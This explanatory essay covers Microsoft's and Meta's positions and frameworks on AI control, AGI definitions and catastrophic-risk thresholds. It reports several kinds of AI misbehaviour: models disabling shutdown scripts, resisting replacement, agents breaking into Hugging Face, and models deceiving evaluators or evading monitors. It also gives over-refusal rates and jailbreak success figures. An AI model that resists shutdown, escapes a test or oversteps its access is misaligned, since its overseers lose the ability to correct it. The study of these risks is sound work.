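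Models also resist shutdown without any training of this kind. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave models simple problems to solve and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Several, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. They did so more often when told they would never run again. Statements about a model's survival can therefore affect its behaviour, though its drive to finish the task may explain much of the resistance.

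Researchers could better test Suleyman's claim by training three copies of one model to accept shutdown. They would also teach one copy that it might be conscious and another that it is not, and teach the third nothing about consciousness. They could then give all three the chance to disable an off switch.

Anthropic has argued that some welfare measures make models safer. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of its released models and to interview them before retiring them, partly because Claude had misbehaved in tests when it faced replacement. A model may be less likely to resist replacement if it is told that its weights will be kept. That is plausible, but it needs testing as much as Suleyman's fear does.

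### Microsoft's draft code

Two days before the essay, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for the company's own models. The draft is 37 pages long, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reported that Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft. The company planned to take comments for six weeks, publish a revised version later in the year and use the revision to guide development from 2027.

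The code puts its own rules first, then the policies of the business that deploys a model, then the user's instructions. Neither the business nor the user can override the code's absolute limits, such as the ban on help with biological weapons, or its requirements for human control. A model has to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. It may not set its own goals, give itself more access or hide its actions from auditors. If it can't finish a task without breaking a rule, it has to fail the task. An agent that followed this rule would have accepted a low score instead of breaking into Hugging Face.

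Models must also communicate in ways people can understand, both in their working and in messages to other AI systems. They may not claim consciousness, feelings or legal personhood. Microsoft's reason, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, is that training systems to imitate "consciousness-like states increases the challenge of containment, control, and alignment".

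Microsoft and Anthropic ask for much the same behaviour on shutdown, but they differ in what they tell a model about itself and in how they hope to get it to comply. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Anthropic's constitution encourages Claude to think of its values "as its own". BCS's *From compliance to comprehension* suggests that a model that knows the reasons for its rules may be more resilient but could still be unpredictable. A model that agrees with a rule may apply it sensibly in a situation nobody foresaw, but one with views of its own may also decide that the rule is wrong.

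Microsoft's code is so far a statement of intentions. The company plans to test 15 behaviours. In one scenario, reported by InfoCom, a model must stop a file transfer when told to, without undoing the completed part on its own initiative. Microsoft used its own MAI-Thinking-1 to generate the sample tests, which are all conversations. These tests are a poor guide to how an agent would behave after days of work with access to a company's computers.

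### What changed in his warnings

Suleyman used stronger language that week. On 17 September he told the BBC that companies whose AI systems set their own objectives, earn money and own assets are "essentially seeding a new silicon species", according to Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman*. Correio Braziliense's *O alerta de chefe da Microsoft sobre a IA* (2026) reported that he said this species would compete with people for resources no matter how much it cared about them. He was warning about systems that companies might build, and he said practical safeguards were available.

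TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* had an even stronger claim in its headline, that AI could become a "catastrophic threat to human civilization" without an urgent public debate. Suleyman also told CNBC that the warnings about AI were not "over-alarmist", and he defended regulation.

As before, Suleyman wanted AI that stays subordinate to people, rejected the pursuit of superintelligence at any cost and offered to give up some autonomy for control. His view of accidents changed more. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's CEO of artificial intelligence believes advocating for rights, model welfare* quotes a passage from August 2025 in which he dismissed the fear that runaway self-improvement or deception could emerge without anyone designing it as a "simplistic anthropomorphism". A year later he wrote that OpenAI's agents had been able to "coordinate, deceive, escape, and self-sacrifice".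 These are odd verbs for systems he calls "internally hollow", though he could reply that they describe the agents' behaviour rather than any feelings.

He also called more urgently for AI laboratories to coordinate, describing the Hugging Face attack as "a warning shot", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Never resist correction, shutdown'*. On this point he is closer to Amodei, whose training methods he was criticizing, than to Zuckerberg.

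Commercial rivalry at best partly explains the attack, because Microsoft had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Teaching AI It's Conscious?* reported that Suleyman also expressed "real respect" for Amodei and his team.

That November, his division advertised models for agents that run around the clock. The draft code permits such agents as long as they stop when their authorisation expires.

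## Nadella's measure of AGI by economic growth, and Microsoft's talk of manageable risk

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive and Suleyman's boss, also says that people must stay in control of AI, but he mostly talks about AI as an economic question. He would judge whether AGI has arrived by how fast the economy grows. He expects the courts to stop companies from deploying systems that nobody will take responsibility for, and he says agents that break into computers are like faulty databases. Other Microsoft leaders have also described the risks as manageable, though they have disagreed about when governments should step in.

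### The 10% test

In an interview he published as *Satya Nadella* in February 2025, Patel pointed out that Microsoft's yearly revenue from AI was $13 billion and might grow tenfold in four years, and asked what the company would do with so much intelligence. Nadella said the first thing to look at was economic growth. If AI was going to be like the Industrial Revolution, he wanted to see growth to match, and rich countries were growing at about 2% a year. He called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for AI companies to announce that they had reached AGI, and said "the real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%."

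If output grows at a rate g each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years:

2% growth: 35 years

5% growth: 14 years

10% growth: 7 years

Over a 35-year career, a worker would see the economy double at 2% annual growth and grow 28-fold at 10%. Patel put the world economy at about $100 trillion, so the first year of 10% growth would add about $10 trillion.

Nadella was speaking loosely. He also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for rich countries. He said their 2% growth came to zero after inflation, but the usual figure of about 2% already excludes inflation. He also got the history wrong. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimate that British output grew by no more than about 2% a year between 1780 and 1831, so the Industrial Revolution would have failed his test. China grew at nearly 10% a year for three decades, but it did so by catching up with richer countries.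 The world economy has not grown by even 7% in any year covered by the World Bank's figures, which start in 1961. AI could therefore change the world as much as steam power did and still not count as AGI by his measure.

### Benefit and hazard

The best argument for the test is that growth is hard to fake. A developer can choose benchmarks its model does well on, or train the model on similar questions. Even an honest score can depend on the set-up, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 did. Government statisticians, who don't work for AI companies, measure economic output. The test also draws attention to the people who are supposed to benefit from AI. Nadella told Patel that the big winners should be the industries that use AI, not the technology companies.

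AI companies can still raise output a little just by spending money, because building a data centre counts as output even if nobody uses it. Patel asked whether Microsoft should be investing $800 billion, which would equal 0.8% of the world economy, instead of $80 billion. Nadella anticipated this problem when he said growth "can't just be supply-side."

However, growth measures the benefits of AI and reflects very little of its danger. The research firm Gartner put worldwide spending on cybersecurity at a little over $200 billion in 2025. If AI doubled that industry's output, the world economy would get a one-time boost of about 0.2%. AI that is good at finding security flaws could also let attackers do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and some of the repair work would count towards growth. A model that helped someone make a pathogen might add nothing to output before the pathogen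 spread.

Economic growth also lags behind technical capability. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share reached about half only around 1920, after owners had redesigned factories to suit them. Nadella expects a similar delay with AI. He told Patel that companies had changed how they made forecasts only after email and spreadsheets replaced faxes and memos, and that reorganising office work around AI agents would take time too. An attacker can use a new model without waiting for companies to reorganise, and METR's measurements suggest that models' abilities have grown faster than many large companies change their procedures.

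Even 10% growth would not show that AI was going well by Nadella's own standards. He told Patel that a democracy could not function if capital earned a return and labour did not. Patel put wages at around $60 trillion, or 60% of the world economy. Growth of 10% a year would meet Nadella's measure and double output in about seven years, but if wages stood still, labour's share would fall to 30%.

Nadella offered economic growth as a measure of AGI, but he did not say that slow growth means AI is safe. Anyone who adopts his test should not dismiss other measurements along with the marketing claims. A benchmark for hacking or biology can reveal a danger years before it shows up in economic statistics, and Microsoft's own safety framework grades models by capability.

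It is also unclear how near Nadella thought AGI was. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that beneath his friendly manner he was rejecting the idea that it would come soon. When Patel asked whether AI would ever automate all mental work, Nadella said that such work keeps changing. AI might sort his email and then learn to do whatever he did instead, but "there will be a third thing." Patel replied that horses are still useful on some terrain, but nobody employs millions of them. Nadella was predicting what would happen to jobs, and a machine that could do everything people do today would be AGI by most definitions even if people found new work. The post is probably right that he was sceptical, but he gave no date and did not say AGI was impossible.

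### Courts, rogue states and sandboxes

Patel reminded Nadella of a line in his 2017 book, that people might be "birthing a new species, one whose intelligence may have no upper limits". Nadella replied that people would need to be able to trust such a system before anyone called it a species, and that the law was probably the biggest limit on how powerful AI could become. People own property, have rights and are liable for what they do, so in his view no company can deploy a powerful system unless some person takes responsibility for it. He said an AI takeoff, in which systems rapidly improve beyond human control, "may be a real problem", but that it would reach the courts first, and that "no society is going to allow for some human to say, 'AI did that.'"

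This is a good reason to expect companies to be careful about what they sell to a bank or a hospital, but a weaker reason to think a takeoff could not happen, because a developer can train and test a system without asking a court or finding a customer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had to decide whether to accept the liability. Courts also can't make a company pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, which is a problem for Zuckerberg's argument about liability too.

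Patel objected that some other country might have more permissive laws. Nadella answered that no society would be indifferent, and that the world already knows how to deal with rogue states and criminals. But punishing a state does not always stop it. North Korea still has nuclear weapons after two decades of sanctions over its nuclear programme.

Nadella also described engineering controls. Patel brought up Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to persuade a New York Times reporter to leave his wife in 2023, and asked what Microsoft would do about swarms of misaligned agents that ran for weeks. Nadella said the company set aside computing power for alignment work and would have to monitor agents as it already monitors software for cyberattacks. It would deploy them first where people could limit what they did. Before letting an agent run a large company, he might want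 a guarantee that it could not leave its sandbox. When Patel pointed out that models could already search the web, Nadella replied that developers could still control where a model's code ran and whether they kept it afterwards.

Sydney is a fair example of this approach working. Microsoft (2023), in an update for the British government's AI Safety Summit, listed its measures for Bing Chat, including a limit on exchanges per session to stop conversations from drifting. Testers had missed some of the chatbot's behaviour before its release, but the company could fix it because the failure was embarrassing and did little harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were a harder test, and Microsoft's closest AI partner could not give the guarantee Nadella had wanted seventeen months earlier.

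### AGI in the OpenAI contracts

When Nadella complained about companies that announce their own AGI, Microsoft had a contract under which it could lose a great deal if OpenAI made such an announcement. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when it had built one, and Microsoft's licence did not cover technology from that point on.

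Microsoft and OpenAI also defined AGI financially. Their agreement reportedly tied it to $100 billion in profits, the maximum that OpenAI's early investors could receive, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*. This made AGI easier to identify, but profit has little to do with how intelligent or dangerous a system is. Microsoft's operating income for the year to June 2026 was $155.2 billion, according to India.com's *'Working on reducing the cost of AI-powered services'*, yet its products are not generally considered AGI. The $100 billion threshold is also far below Nadella's own standard of 10% growth, since it equals 0.1% of the world economy.

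The companies revised these terms twice:

| Period | Who decided that AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Until October 2025 | OpenAI's board | Access to AGI and later technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, with an expert panel to verify its claim | Exclusive rights, and access to OpenAI's research methods |
| From April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

Microsoft (2025) announced the panel in October 2025. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Under a separate term, which Willison quotes, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop its models, until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel was a real improvement because it took the decision on whether AGI had been reached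 away from a company with a direct financial interest in it, though Microsoft still stood to lose if the panel decided that it had.

In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process had not changed, but two months later they dropped the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and that OpenAI will pay it royalties through 2030. When Astra's benchmark scores started a new argument about AGI that September, Microsoft's licence no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached.

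Nadella's scepticism in 2025 therefore suited Microsoft, which had good reason to want a much harder test for AGI than an announcement by OpenAI. This does not show that he was insincere, and he continued to judge AI by its benefits to the wider economy after the clause was gone.

### Smith, Schwarz and the licensing proposal

In May 2023, two of Microsoft's senior leaders took conflicting positions on government action. Early that month, Michael Schwarz, then the company's chief economist, told a World Economic Forum meeting in Geneva that bad actors would certainly use AI and do real damage, for example by sending spam or trying to influence elections. But he advised governments not to regulate AI until it had caused meaningful harm. He gave the example of driving licences, which governments introduced only after dozens of people had died in car accidents. He thought regulators would have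 got the rules wrong if they had acted when there were only two cars on the road.

On 25 May Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, published a plan to regulate AI before it caused harm. He wanted governments to require "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as electricity grids and water supplies, much as they require emergency brakes on lifts, buses and trains. Governments would decide which systems needed brakes, developers would build them in, and operators would test them regularly. The systems would run only in licensed data centres, where a second set of controls could stop them if the first failed.

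Smith's plan also called for licences for the most capable models. In its submission to the British government later that year, Microsoft supported a "globally coordinated licensing regime" for developing and deploying them. Regulators would use it to assess how developers identified and managed risks, and would receive information early enough to act on it. Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, which was published five days after Smith's plan.

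Schwarz's advice conflicts with the licensing proposal, because a licence restricts a developer before anyone has been hurt. Governments could partly reconcile the two by waiting for evidence of harm before acting on spam, and licensing only models that might cause a catastrophe. But Schwarz spoke about AI in general. His comparison with cars works when each accident is small enough that society can bear the early ones and learn from them. If the first serious accident might kill a million people, waiting for it is a terrible way to learn what the rules should be. By his own standard, the case for regulation is also much stronger since the attack on Hugging Face, which caused real harm.

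Safety brakes are a sensible precaution, but they apply only to AI that an operator has put in charge of infrastructure. They would not stop an agent that broke in from outside. A lift's brake works because engineers know what a falling lift looks like and because a stationary lift is safe. An AI system that runs a power grid might fail in ways that nobody notices, and switching it off suddenly could cause a blackout unless people were ready to take over.

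Smith did not think the most extreme danger was close. In November 2023, after reports that OpenAI researchers had warned their board about a powerful discovery, he told reporters in Britain that there was no chance of a superintelligent system within the next twelve months. He said it would take years, perhaps many decades, but that the time to work on safety was now. LeCun, by contrast, used similar forecasts to argue that it was too early to worry about alignment. Smith was right about the twelve months, and his longer forecast is still open, though Microsoft set up its own superintelligence team two years later.

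Microsoft's record also lends some support to the case for outside regulators. The company told the British government that its joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI reviewed new models above certain capability thresholds before release, and had reviewed GPT-4. In 2024 the New York Times reported a claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but if a company can skip its own safety review, someone outside the company needs to check too.

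### Nadella's statements in 2026

In 2026 Nadella talked more about who would benefit from AI. At Davos he warned that the industry had to do something useful with AI or "quickly lose social permission" (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella*). He was talking partly about the electricity data centres use. He had used the same phrase with Patel a year earlier to explain why companies could not release something harmful. In June he warned that AI dominance could "hollow out entire industries" (Moore, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*) and compared the moment to the early years of globalisation.

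He was more direct about control in a post on 13 September, after Amodei had asked the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI was "not worth pursuing" unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control, as Compton (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*. Hindustan Times' *‘Can’t be controlled by a handful’* quotes more of the post, in which he welcomed embedded evaluators and "the research, focus, and deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right". He also wanted AI's benefits to spread faster, and both open and closed models to thrive. Open models are hard to reconcile with the deployment licences Microsoft asked for in 2023, since anyone can deploy them.

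Two days later the hosts of the All-In podcast asked Nadella whether developers needed to slow down. *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权* (林, 2026) gives his answers in Chinese. Nadella said the most important thing was to spread the technology widely and keep the market diverse and competitive. But he said no amount of time spent on testing was too much. He supported independent testers and continuous monitoring of agents, with records that auditors could check. He called it a bug when agents hack into systems to complete a task. If a database had a bug that lost customers' data, he said, the only choice would be to stop at once and fix it, and AI laboratories should do the same.

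Calling the attack a bug makes it sound routine, but it only partly resembles an ordinary bug. Engineers can usually reproduce a database error, find the faulty code and confirm that they have fixed it. The hacking came from what the agents had learned in training, so there is no single faulty line of code to fix. If developers block one route, a capable agent may find another, as Russell's coffee robot would. Nadella himself said that AI was an experimental science and that people did not yet fully understand how to build intelligence, whereas engineers largely understand how to build databases.

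His conclusion is stricter than his language, however. A developer that followed his rule would have to halt whenever its agents broke into a system without permission, and could not restart until it had fixed the cause. OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training after the attack roughly fits this rule. Nadella says a company must stop when it finds faults of this kind, whereas Zuckerberg leaves each company to decide what its incentives require. Nadella did not say who should enforce the rule or how anyone would know that a developer had fixed the fault.

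Later that month he called the AI industry "way too self-obsessed" and said that ordinary people want to see its benefits (Endicott, 2026, *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed*). In his annual letter in October, he used the language of superintelligence to discuss costs, writing that customers would compare what they paid for AI with the results they got.

By November he was calling himself "AGI-pilled", slang for someone convinced that AGI will change everything. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) reproduces The Verge's report of the conversation, in which he made clear that he meant AGI's effect on the economy and politics. He feared that one model could learn every business and put every other company out of work. He said such a model would have no limits and "can take over the government." He also argued that no politician in a democracy could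 win an election if capital earned everything and labour nothing.

In February 2025 Nadella had told Patel that one company was unlikely to dominate AI, because business customers want several suppliers, open models would limit what closed ones could charge, and governments would intervene. In September 2026 he still believed that open models constrained closed ones. His November warning was conditional and came after a question about Anthropic's new office software, which competes with Microsoft's. But the danger he described was by far the most serious he had raised in public, and faster economic growth could hide it.

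## The catastrophic-risk thresholds in Meta's safety framework

Nadella's rule is that a laboratory should stop at once when its agents break into other people's systems, but it doesn't specify who decides what went wrong and whether it has been fixed. Meta has a written policy meant to settle such questions in advance. It lists the catastrophes Meta wants to prevent, the tests that show how close a model comes to enabling one, and what the company must do at each level of risk. Several of its premises are hard to reconcile with LeCun's and Zuckerberg's public statements.

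### From the Seoul commitments to version 2

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Meta, Microsoft and 14 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

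Meta (2025) issued its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. Version 2 is called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Its change log dates this version 7 April 2026, the day before Meta released Muse Spark.

By then a California law, SB 53, was in force. It took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, protect whistleblowers, and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Version 2 uses the same figure and adds whistleblower procedures and internal-use reports. Meta does not say that the law prompted these changes, but the law probably explains some of them. To that extent, the framework is weaker evidence for Zuckerberg's view that companies will restrain themselves.

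### How Meta defines a catastrophe

Meta starts with an outcome, such as a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Its staff, sometimes with outside experts, then work out "threat scenarios", the ways AI could cause that outcome. In one scenario, an AI system finds and exploits a flaw in popular software that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. For each scenario, Meta lists the abilities a model would need and designs tests for them. Meta asks whether the model could "substantially contribute" to the scenario, which it defines as being "a material factor" in it.

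An outcome gets onto the list only if it meets four conditions:

- It is plausible, so Meta can trace a causal path to it and simulate at least one scenario along the way.
- It is catastrophic, with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects.
- It is "net new", so nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost with existing tools other than general-purpose AI.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable, so people either feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to undo it.

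These conditions keep the list short enough to test. Version 2 has three outcomes in cybersecurity, three in chemical and biological weapons, and two in loss of control. But the first condition leaves out any danger that nobody yet knows how to simulate, however likely it is. Meta acknowledges that it cannot anticipate every scenario. It leaves harms that build up slowly, or that people can partly repair, to its other safety processes.

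### "Stop development" and "Develop with Mitigations"

Both versions have three risk levels. Meta assigns a level before it adds safeguards, and the level determines what it must do next.

| Level | Version 1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: "Stop development" | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: "Develop with Mitigations" |
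| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it: "Do not release" | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Moderate (version 2 adds "or lower") | The model gives no significant uplift: "Release" | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario: "Deploy" |

The full texts of the two versions of Meta's framework are more alike than their labels, which suggest that Meta has retreated. In version 1, Meta wrote that if it could not mitigate a critical risk, "we will stop development", but it meant a pause while it looked for safeguards and for other obstacles that might still prevent the catastrophe. It would resume once it had found enough. Meta could also release a high-risk model after safeguards had reduced its risk to moderate. In version 2, Meta says it will continue developing a critical-risk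 model only if safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Both versions imply a halt if no safeguard works.

Still, the table in version 2 lets Meta proceed with a critical model "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels", and does not define "acceptable". An executive who wanted to continue could rely on that wording more easily than on "stop development". According to the change log, all thresholds "now permit proceeding" with sufficient safeguards.

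Meta wrote in April that the update "strengthens the standards and safeguards" for its most capable models. It did strengthen the test that decides which models need safeguards. Under version 1, a model uniquely enabled a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If three companies each had a model that could guide a small group through making a pathogen, none of the models would be unique, so none would be rated critical. Version 1's glossary also limited frontier AI to models that exceeded the most advanced ones, though its introduction included models that matched them. A dangerous model from a company that trailed its rivals would therefore rarely reach the top risk level.

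Version 2 closes most of this gap. A model now counts as frontier AI if it is likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's earlier models, or at least as capable as one that Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards. A model also counts if it used at least 10^26 operations. The capability criteria matter more because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Fortune reported Meta's claim that it could match its older Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power.

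Meta also changed the "net new" condition. Version 1 compared an outcome with what people could do using any existing tools, while version 2 leaves general-purpose AI out of the comparison. A catastrophe can therefore still count as net new even if a rival's carelessly released model already made it possible. This answers part of the objection that judging each release by its marginal risk lets danger accumulate. But Meta did not apply the change to its definition of an uplift study, which still allows the comparison group to use existing AI models. A study could therefore find little uplift simply because those models are already dangerous.

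Version 2 also covers attacks on networks with ordinary defences. In version 1, from 2025, the main hacking outcome was a fully automated attack on a corporate network with the best available defences. Version 2 requires only defences typical for that kind of network. The hospitals that WannaCry disrupted in 2017 had machines without the latest security fix, so a similar attack would not have fitted version 1's description.

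Version 2 is stricter about which models need safeguards but somewhat looser about what Meta promises if the safeguards fail. The looser promises would matter most in an emergency. So far the stricter requirements have mattered more, because Meta has put models at the high level but has not reported any at the critical level.

### "Commercially practicable", and who signs off

For models at the critical level, Meta promises to prevent theft of the weights and tampering with them "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The phrase appears in both versions of the framework and qualifies only the security promise, so Meta could not use it to justify releasing a critical model. The promise for high-risk models has no such qualifier, although the theft of a critical model would be worse.

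This leaves Meta with an awkward choice if good security turns out to be very expensive. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that closed developers could not protect their weights from spies working for a state such as China. If he is right, keeping a critical model in-house would not protect it from such a state. Meta would then have to stop developing the model under the standard in the body of version 2, unless some other safeguard reduced the danger, but the security clause alone would let it take commercially practicable security measures and continue.

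Version 1 left release decisions to an unnamed leadership team. Version 2 gives them to the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and a director of alignment and risk who reports to him. One passage allows either of them to approve a model, while another requires the chief AI officer's approval. Naming the officials makes it easier to hold someone responsible. But Wang also runs the division that builds the models, and no outsider can veto his decision. Employees can report violations anonymously, but the reports go to the same two officials and Meta's internal governance staff. The board oversees compliance in general.

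### The screen for hacking ability

Meta's cybersecurity test is the most precise in the framework. It starts with capture-the-flag challenges, where the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. The simple ones involve a single target with few defences. If a model reaches 75% success within ten tries in any one category of these challenges, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and does not deploy it before running harder tests.

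This bar is lower than it sounds. If a model has a probability p of solving a challenge on one try, and the tries are independent, then

P(at least one success in ten tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^10

With p = 0.13, this comes to about 75%, so a model that fails 87% of the time can reach the threshold. This makes sense for a screen, because an attacker can usually try again and a false alarm only means some extra testing for Meta.

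In practice, a model tends to fail the same challenges repeatedly, so its tries are not independent. On Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level challenges, Muse Spark solved 65.4% on the first try, 79.0% within ten tries and 82.2% within thirty, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). If each try had had an independent 65.4% chance of success on every challenge, the model would have solved nearly all of them within ten tries. A ten-try score is therefore closer to a count of the challenges a model can solve at all.

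Muse Spark scored 79.0% on the screening test, high enough to move on to more realistic tests. These require a model to break into a network, move between machines and reach a goal, or to find and exploit a serious flaw in real software. Meta says a high rating depends on "reliable and consistent success" in these tests, but one of its examples requires only one completed attack within ten tries, as long as it sets off no standard alarms. The two standards are quite far apart, which leaves the final rating partly to judgement.

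Muse Spark completed none of ten full attack scenarios, so Meta rated its cyber risk moderate or lower. Irregular, an outside security firm, supplied the scenarios and ran them independently. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* calls the results consistent with Meta's assessment. The model solved 19 of 27 isolated tasks but could not combine single steps into a complete attack.

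### Loss of control

Version 1 did not cover loss of control. Meta wanted to concentrate on the outcomes it considered most urgent, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and to avoid spreading its efforts over "a wide range of theoretical risks". Fourteen months later, version 2 made loss of control one of its three areas. Meta counts a case as loss of control only if people have no feasible way to regain control and the systems could significantly affect the world.

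Meta assumes that an uncontrolled system would sooner or later stop performing as intended and cause catastrophic harm, so it watches for the failure of two existing controls rather than trying to list the disasters that might follow. The first control is its ability to judge a model's safety before deployment, which could fail if AI development advanced faster than testing or if models behaved differently in tests than in use. The second is its ability to monitor a model in operation, which could fail if the model disabled its monitors or learned to hide from them.

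A model first faces fairly simple tests, such as whether it can consistently complete programming tasks that take a skilled person two hours or more. If it passes one of them, Meta checks whether it can do the research of a senior Meta engineer, or can recognise and deceive its evaluators without getting caught. Meta also looks for signs that AI progress in general is speeding up, by checking whether a model saturates new benchmarks within six months of their release, in several fields and at least twice in each field within 18 months.

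OpenAI's Astra would probably not have met this last test in September 2026. Its comparable score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% about six months after the benchmark came out, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath lasted about 14 months. But the test is slow because it needs two benchmarks in each of several fields, so progress could accelerate for a year or more before the test confirmed it.

The framework's biggest gap is containment. Meta describes AI systems that copy their own weights to outside computers or acquire money and computing power, but it lists these among the "emerging" risks that need more research and have no thresholds yet. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, and by early August the public knew that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing. Neither incident proves that an AI takeover is coming, but both are closer to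 this emerging risk than to the two risks Meta measures. Meta has promised to update the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate, and the break-ins appear to be such a reason.

### Additional tests for open weights

For a closed model, Meta assumes that attackers can only send prompts, though they may use the best available methods of bypassing its refusals. If Meta plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, it also has to consider attackers who train the model further. Meta then does this kind of training in the dangerous field to estimate how capable an attacker could make the model.

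These are the right tests, because people who have the weights can remove a model's refusals cheaply. For the same reason, a safe result for a closed model does not automatically apply to an open one. Meta says its assessment of Muse Spark did not include malicious fine-tuning, since users had no access to the weights.

This matters most for chemical and biological risk. Meta judged Muse Spark high risk here before safeguards, and reduced the risk partly by adding filters around the model and monitoring users. Neither safeguard works when someone runs the weights on their own machine. Meta also filtered the training data, according to its launch announcement. That protection stays with the weights, but it is unclear how much dangerous knowledge the filtering removed. Under its own rules, Meta could publish a model with similar abilities only after showing that the remaining safeguards survive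 retraining. It released Muse Spark Open before publishing the full report that could show this.

### What Meta found in its Muse models

Meta promises a preparedness report for each major release, covering the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for the release decision. The first came out on 28 April 2026, twenty days after Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version in which several agents work on a problem together, and assigns it the same risk levels as Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) describes a stronger model that outside developers could build into their own software.

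| | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | High | High |
| Cyber risk before safeguards | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out |
| Loss-of-control risk | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Risk in all three areas after safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Cybench, one try | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Cybench, ten tries | 79.0% | 97.0% |
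| Full attack scenarios completed | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Harmful actions in the Agentic Misalignment test | 47.7% | 1.1% |

Meta rated Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a threat scenario. The model scored 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the expert virologists' average. Meta focused on two outcomes, known weapons spreading to less skilled people and skilled groups producing more powerful ones. It thought the model might pose similar risks for a third outcome, the development of new biological weapons, but left a full assessment for later deployments.

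Meta then had to show that its safeguards worked. The framework's example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of dangerous biology requests, and at least 40% when the user tries standard tricks. The second figure is very low, because if a trick works 60% of the time and tries are independent, an attacker who tries three times has a 94% chance of getting at least one answer. Muse Spark did far better than this. The deployed system refused about 98% of the requests in the main test and more than 90% under each of five standard tricks. However, those tricks were fixed, and Meta had not yet tested biology requests with attacks that adapt to the model's replies. In a broader test of forbidden requests, such attacks succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark without the additional filters.

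Under the new standard, Meta treated Muse Spark 1.1 as high risk until it had added safeguards, even though the model was far behind its rivals. The model completed one of the ten attack scenarios, in one of 20 attempts, for a success rate of 0.5% across the set. Meta cites 26.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 16.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Under version 1, Meta could have argued that a model so far behind enabled nothing unique.

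The safeguards also made the models less useful. Meta reported that the faster version of its Meta AI assistant refused 30.3% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, compared with 11.0% for Muse Spark without the extra filters. Accepting this is evidence of restraint, since a company that cared only about pleasing customers would not do so. But customers frustrated by refusals can also press Meta to loosen its safeguards. With Muse Spark 1.1, Meta said it was working to reduce such refusals while keeping the model hard to misuse.

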